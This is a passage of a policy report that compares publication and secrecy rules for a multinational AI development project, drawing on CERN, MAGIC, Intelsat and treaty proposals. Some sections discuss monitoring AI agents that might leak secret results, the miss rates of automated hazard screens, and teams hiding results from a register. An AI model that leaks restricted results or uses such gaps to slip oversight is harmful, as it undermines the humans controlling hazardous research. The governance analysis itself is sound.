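A redacted paper is the best of these options for most applicants, because the committee already knows how to read one. If even a redacted paper would reveal too much, a referee's letter is the only way to describe an individual's part in a team's work. Neither protects priority very well, because a redacted paper may omit the idea that a rival later claims, and a letter may be too vague to show who had it first.

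A commitment fills that gap and takes very little effort, so it makes sense to add one to either. A pseudonymous author could also commit to a signed statement of authorship and reveal it once it was safe. A list of hashes alone would not help anyone get an interview.

If a job applicant has one open paper, one redacted paper and two secret ones, the hiring committee could read the first two and ask a cleared referee about the others. It could also test the applicant's understanding through a talk on a related subject that is safe to discuss. If the secret papers were published three years later, their commitments would show that the applicant's team had not copied a rival. That would help with a promotion but come too late for the first job.

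Commitments and sealed deposits also depend on who controls the contents. An employee who leaves a secure laboratory can't take the manuscript, and nobody can open the commitment without the exact file and the random string. An employer could make the evidence useless by losing the file or by refusing to release it after the danger has passed. A steward outside the employer's control could prevent this by holding copies of both, if told when to open the commitment.

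## Designing publication rules for a joint AI project

In a joint AI project, several governments would share control over what researchers could publish, and they would need to agree on the rules before hiring anyone. No such project appears to exist yet. The nearest guides are two international organisations from other fields and a few proposals, most of which cover security in far more detail than publication.

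### What existing models offer

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the most open rule. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars it from military work and requires its results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". Gentil-Beccot and Dahlkemper (2025) still quote this rule at the start of their presentation *Open Science at CERN and CERN Open Science Office*.

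CERN can keep its promise to publish fairly easily because it studies high-energy particles and closely related subjects, which rarely produce hazardous results. Its member states can also withhold their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security, so the duty to publish binds only the laboratory. A joint AI project could not avoid military uses by choosing a harmless subject, but it could copy the rule that forbids CERN staff to take instructions from any government. This would make it harder for one state to pressure a reviewer.

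The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be almost the opposite of CERN. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one secure facility as the only place in the world that could legally develop advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for breaking their nondisclosure agreements. After leaving, they could not work on similar AI projects. *Taking control* (2023), which describes the same institution, adds an isolated computer network and security clearances.

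MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it with any other researcher, even one from a member country. Hausenloy and colleagues have a good reason for including safety research. MAGIC's scientists might find a way to get the same performance from a smaller and less opaque model, and someone else could then use the method to make the largest models much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that suppressing safety research could slow it down, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. They do not specify who would vet the research, how long that could take, or how an author could challenge a refusal.

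The research organisation Forethought prefers a commercial model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, which several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members invested money and received free access to its inventions and technical data. Armed forces built separate satellite systems, and US arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. For AGI, Forethought suggests full access for a few founding members and less for everyone else. A reader commenting on the paper thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project.

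Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. The project would own the intellectual property and hire one or more companies to do the development. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Releasing a trained model for others to download is a major decision, and would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Publishing research is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would be enough, and the United States could approve or block any paper by itself. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress, so the omission may be an oversight, but the other partners should correct it before signing.

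The most detailed rules come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). The agreement would halt work towards AI much smarter than people, although a globally monitored development project could be one of the conditions for lifting the halt. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

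Three of the treaty's other provisions would suit a joint project. Researchers could ask the office whether their work was restricted, each country would have a secure way to report accidental discoveries, and no contract could stop anyone from reporting a violation. A joint project would need to add a deadline for the office to answer researchers' questions, since the draft sets none.

### Which safety research could rivals share?

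*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers four risks of joint research. Such research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

The 2025 paper "In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" suggests that rivals could most easily work together on verification methods and shared protocols. A verification method checks a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. This usually confirms something the developer already knows, so it is unlikely to make the system more capable. A partner could secretly build in a way to cheat, but developing the method in public and paying people to find flaws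 would make that harder. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly consist of what all the partners already know.

Rules for shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder to design. Computers and software bought for safety research can also serve other purposes. An evaluation may use techniques that get the best performance from a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model. For example, telling language models to think step by step greatly improved their results on many tasks. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less than tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

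In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. The researchers assessed the risks of cooperation but left its benefits for later research, so a joint AI project might still decide that work in a risky area was worth sharing.

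### Why the older rules are not enough

A joint project would have to follow several countries' secrecy laws, whereas a national laboratory follows only one country's. It would also have to follow the kind of export controls that obstructed private sharing of the H5N1 papers. Scher and colleagues describe a common rule among intelligence services that nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. Under such a rule, a paper based on information from five countries could need five permissions. If each country had an independent 90% chance of replying within a month, the chance of all five doing so would be 59%.

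The partners would also suspect one another. A government that wants to withhold a paper may be worried about public safety, or it may hope to use the result before anyone else does. Its reviewers could learn much about the other partners by reading every draft. If each partner expects the others to exploit a secret, it has a reason to exploit the secret first. Publishing the result removes that reason, which is an argument for openness that does not arise within a single national laboratory.

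The temptation is strongest when an alignment result also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight high-end AI chips, or the equivalent, for about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. A member could take such an idea home and develop it further in a facility too small for the others to detect.

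AI agents will produce much of the research, and people cannot read all of it. Suppose the agents generate 500 results a week, five of them hazardous, and an automated screen catches 95% of the hazardous ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Human reviewers would have about 30 results to check each week, but the screen would still miss about 13 hazardous results a year.

An agent that has seen a secret result might also reveal it to any member who asks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that outsiders should use AI scientists for sensitive research only through a monitored connection, with identity checks, detailed records and immediate loss of access for misuse. A joint project would need similar controls on its own staff. Monitoring the agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

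Six months is also a long time in AI. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. At that rate, it falls by about 42% during a six-month embargo, so a rival with little computing power gets closer to training such a model without learning the secret. And if others take three months on average to rediscover a result, extending an embargo from three months to six adds only about three weeks of secrecy.

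### Three possible designs

In the *open unless restricted* design, researchers can publish unless reviewers show, before a deadline, that a paper is likely to help someone do serious harm. This is the best design for recruiting researchers who want public careers. It also lets outsiders check for mistakes, which alignment research needs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. A secretive project would probably get even less checking.

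If the project publishes by default, one mistake can release a hazardous method permanently. Reviewers would also find it hard to show that a general improvement in AI training will cause serious harm, so many such improvements would be published. And a sudden silence about one subject shows rivals where to look, as it did when fission papers vanished from Western journals.

The *closed unless released* design avoids these problems. A paper stays unpublished if a reviewer is too busy to respond, and withholding it attracts no attention because many others are unpublished too. The project can wait to publish a result until it understands it, which may matter a great deal if the result could help someone build an AI system that nobody can control. But harmless papers will also go unpublished, and managers can hide failures just by doing nothing. Countries outside the project would also have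 more reason to fear what it was building.

In the *split* design, an open safety institute works alongside a closed development core. The institute could study verification and protocols, publish normally and employ people from countries excluded from the core. It could also submit its safety claims to conferences. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* argues that peer review gives such claims a legitimacy that a company's or government's own publications lack.

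The split design is weakest at the boundary between the institute and the core. Much alignment research needs the strongest models, which the core would control, so the institute could end up studying older ones. Intelsat had similar difficulty getting technical information from military satellite systems. The core could also use the institute's openness to improve its reputation while publishing almost nothing. Researchers in the core would have the same career problems as those in a fully closed project.

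### A combined design

The design in this section is this report's own proposal and is untested. It combines the open design's deadlines and duty to publish, the closed design's strict protection for a few results, and the split design's outside checking. The time limits and thresholds are starting points for negotiation.

Before work starts, the research team and a review panel agree on a hazard class:

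| Class | Typical work | What the public gets | Time before the restriction needs renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Verification methods, shared protocols, failed approaches without hazardous details | The full paper | No restriction |
| Partial | Alignment methods that raise capability, tests for dangerous abilities | A paper without the hazardous details | 3 months |
| Closed | Results that would directly help someone do serious harm | A count of restricted results and a combined cryptographic commitment | 6 months |

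An alignment method belongs in the partial class only if the project's own tests show that it reduces the computation needed for a given performance by more than 20%. This threshold stops reviewers from restricting every promising idea. A separate rule covers flaws in other organisations' software: the project tells the developer within two days and publishes the details after a repair or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

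A result then goes through the following steps:

1. The team enters it in a dated register, with the names of the people involved and a description of what they and their AI agents did. If the result is more hazardous than expected, the team tells the panel within two days, and the panel can change its class.
2. Three reviewers from different member states have 14 days to respond. Withholding anything beyond what the class already covers takes two objections, each with signed reasons explaining who could do harm and how.
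3. If the reviewers miss the deadline, substitutes have another seven days. If they also miss it, an open paper comes out in full and a partial paper comes out without the agreed details. A closed result stays closed.
4. The steward, an organisation outside the project's management, receives the withheld material. It gives vetted researchers from every member state access to partial-class details on the same day, so that no member gets a head start.
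5. An author who disagrees can appeal to a body outside the project, which has 14 days to decide.
6. Under the sunset clause, the panel must renew each restriction with new written reasons. If it doesn't, the details of a partial paper become public, and the steward opens a closed result to vetted researchers outside the project. A restriction also ends early if defenders fix the problem or someone else publishes the result.

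Commercial or diplomatic embarrassment is not a valid reason to withhold a paper. The project can protect a trade secret through a separate procedure, labelled as trade-secret protection and with its own time limit.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organisation for sharing information about AI security. It suggests exploring tiered access, membership fees and safe-harbour rules, which would protect people who share information in good faith. Such an organisation could act as steward, but it would have to deal with competition law and with contracts that prevent companies from sharing information.

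The founding treaty has to deal with national secrecy laws, because the project cannot change them through its own rules. Each government would declare in advance which of its information remains under its control, and teams would keep that information out of joint papers. The governments would agree not to classify anything else the project produces without the panel's approval. They would also issue a standing export licence covering the steward and all vetted staff, so that colleagues would not need a new licence to share each draft.

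#### The register and employment contracts

The register records which authors reached a result first, even while the result is secret. For open and partial papers, the public can see the date, the contributors and the date of the next review. For closed results, the project publishes only a monthly count and one commitment covering all of them, because a separate entry might reveal that a particular team had made a discovery. The steward keeps the manuscripts and everything needed to open the commitments later.

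Describing each person's contribution matters more when agents do most of the work. An applicant named on a paper may have only started the agents and checked their final answer, so an employer learns little from the name alone. If the applicant chose the problem, noticed that the agents' first explanation was wrong and designed the decisive test, the register should record that.

The employment contract would include these terms:

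- Job offers state the hazard class of the first project. If the class later becomes stricter, the researcher can move to another project without losing pay.
- Researchers on partial or closed work spend one day a week on open research.
- The steward arranges a letter from an outside referee within ten working days of a request.
- Before a researcher leaves, the project gives them a written list of what they can discuss in interviews.
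- The project can delay a researcher's next job only to protect a specific closed result. It pays full salary during the delay, which can last no longer than six months.
- Researchers can always speak to approved evaluators and report violations of the treaty.

These terms are much easier on researchers than the open-ended restrictions on later work in the MAGIC proposal. Money can also help keep people with hazardous knowledge in safe jobs. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in contact with scientists abroad. A joint AI project could pay for a year of open research after a long period of closed work.

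### Four invented results

Suppose the project produces the following results:

- An alignment method makes a model more honest about its mistakes and also cuts the computation needed for training by a third.
- An evaluation finds that an unreleased model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.
- A monitoring system that the project has praised in public turns out to work no better than the one it replaced.
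- AI agents discover a flaw in web software that millions of people use.

In the comparison, the open and combined designs have the same 21-day limit and the same rule for software flaws. The closed design has a capable release committee but no deadline. In the split design, the core produces the first three results and the institute finds the software flaw.

| Result | Design | Who learns what, and when | What the author can show an employer |
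|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | Open unless restricted | Everyone gets the full method by day 21 | A full paper |
| | Closed unless released | Project staff at once, others only if the committee agrees | A referee's letter |
| | Split | Core staff at once, the institute only if the core shares it | A referee's letter |
| | Combined | Everyone gets the main finding by day 21 and normally the method 3 months later. Vetted researchers get the method by day 21 | A redacted paper, then normally the full one |
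| Dangerous ability | Open unless restricted | Safety staff at once. Everyone gets the finding by day 21, without the attack methods | A redacted paper |
| | Closed unless released | Project staff and member governments at once, others only if the committee agrees | A referee's letter |
| | Split | Core staff and member governments at once, the institute if the core wants its help | A referee's letter |
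| | Combined | Safety staff and member governments within 2 days. Everyone gets the finding by day 21, and vetted evaluators can check the details | A redacted paper and a register entry |
| Embarrassing failure | Open unless restricted | Everyone gets the full result by day 21 | A full paper |
| | Closed unless released | Project staff, and others if managers accept the embarrassment | Possibly a referee's letter |
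| | Split | Core staff, and everyone if the institute can repeat the test | Possibly a referee's letter |
| | Combined | Everyone gets the full result by day 21 | A full paper |
| Software flaw | Open unless restricted | The developer within 2 days, everyone after a repair or 90 days | A public notice, then a paper |
| | Closed unless released | The developer if the committee agrees, perhaps after a member's intelligence agency | A public notice at best |
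| | Split | The developer within days, everyone after a repair or an agreed deadline | A public notice, then a paper |
| | Combined | The developer within 2 days, everyone after a repair or 90 days | A public notice, then a paper |

For the embarrassing failure and the software flaw, the combined design does no better than the open one. Both protect the author from a manager who would rather hide bad news, and both give a member's intelligence agency little time to keep the software flaw secret and use it for spying. A project that expects mostly results like these should choose the open design, which is simpler and cheaper.

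The combined design is most useful for the dangerous ability. Under the open design, the public would learn about the ability, but outside experts would have no organised way to check the finding. Under the closed design, outside experts and other developers whose models could soon have the same ability might not hear of it at all. A steward can give independent experts the full evaluation without giving everyone else the attack methods.

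The choice is harder for the alignment method. The open design is better if the method would prevent many failures in other companies' models, because those companies could use it within three weeks. The closed design is better if the method would mainly help a careless developer build a much more powerful system. The combined design gives reviewers three months to find out which is more likely. That is a reasonable compromise when they really don't know, but it delays a useful safety improvement if they are being too cautious.

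### Where the combined design fails

A three-month restriction may not keep the alignment method away from the people who most worry the project's members. Rival developers would learn from the public paper that the method exists and how well it works, and they might need only a few chips to try to find it themselves. Some of the vetted researchers would also work for governments or companies that wanted a more capable model. The steward could identify these researchers and record what they read, but they would still remember the idea when they returned to their other work.

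The 20% threshold could also misclassify a method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that many ideas do well in small experiments but poorly at larger scale, and that the benefit of some important methods depends on model size. A method that saved 10% of the computation in a small test might save half in a very large one. Testing every method at full scale would be expensive and would give the project a more capable model each time a test succeeded.

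The treaty could not stop a determined government from breaking its promise. A member state could order its citizens under national law to stay silent, and they would face prison at home if they obeyed the project's rules instead. The other members could complain or suspend that state's access. But if it supplied most of the chips and money, they would probably accept the secrecy and continue the project. Any member could also leave and keep everything its researchers had learned.

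The register would contain only what people and agents entered in it, and a team might deliberately leave out its best result so that its own government could use it first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests asking at least five employees from different parts of an organisation to sign regular statements that no prohibited research is under way. The project could ask for similar statements that its teams had logged every important result. The signatories could still agree to lie, but this would become riskier with each additional person involved.

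If three people each spent two hours reviewing each of the 30 results that the automated screen flags every week, the project would need about five full-time expert reviewers, plus substitutes. They would be hard to find because they could be doing research instead. The screen would still miss about 13 hazardous results a year, and some of those would appear as ordinary open papers. If the agents became ten times as productive, the project would have to hire ten times as many reviewers, improve the screen or publish a smaller share of its work.

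The sunset clause is least useful for a closed result that has no defence. The panel would have good reasons to renew the restriction every six months, perhaps for decades, and the author would never get the paper. If the panel forgot to renew it, a hazardous result would reach more people. The contract terms would help the author but could not replace a normal publication record. After three years, a junior researcher might leave with a strong reference, two open papers produced in one day a week, and proof that a sealed manuscript existed on a certain date. Many employers would still prefer an applicant with six ordinary papers they could read.
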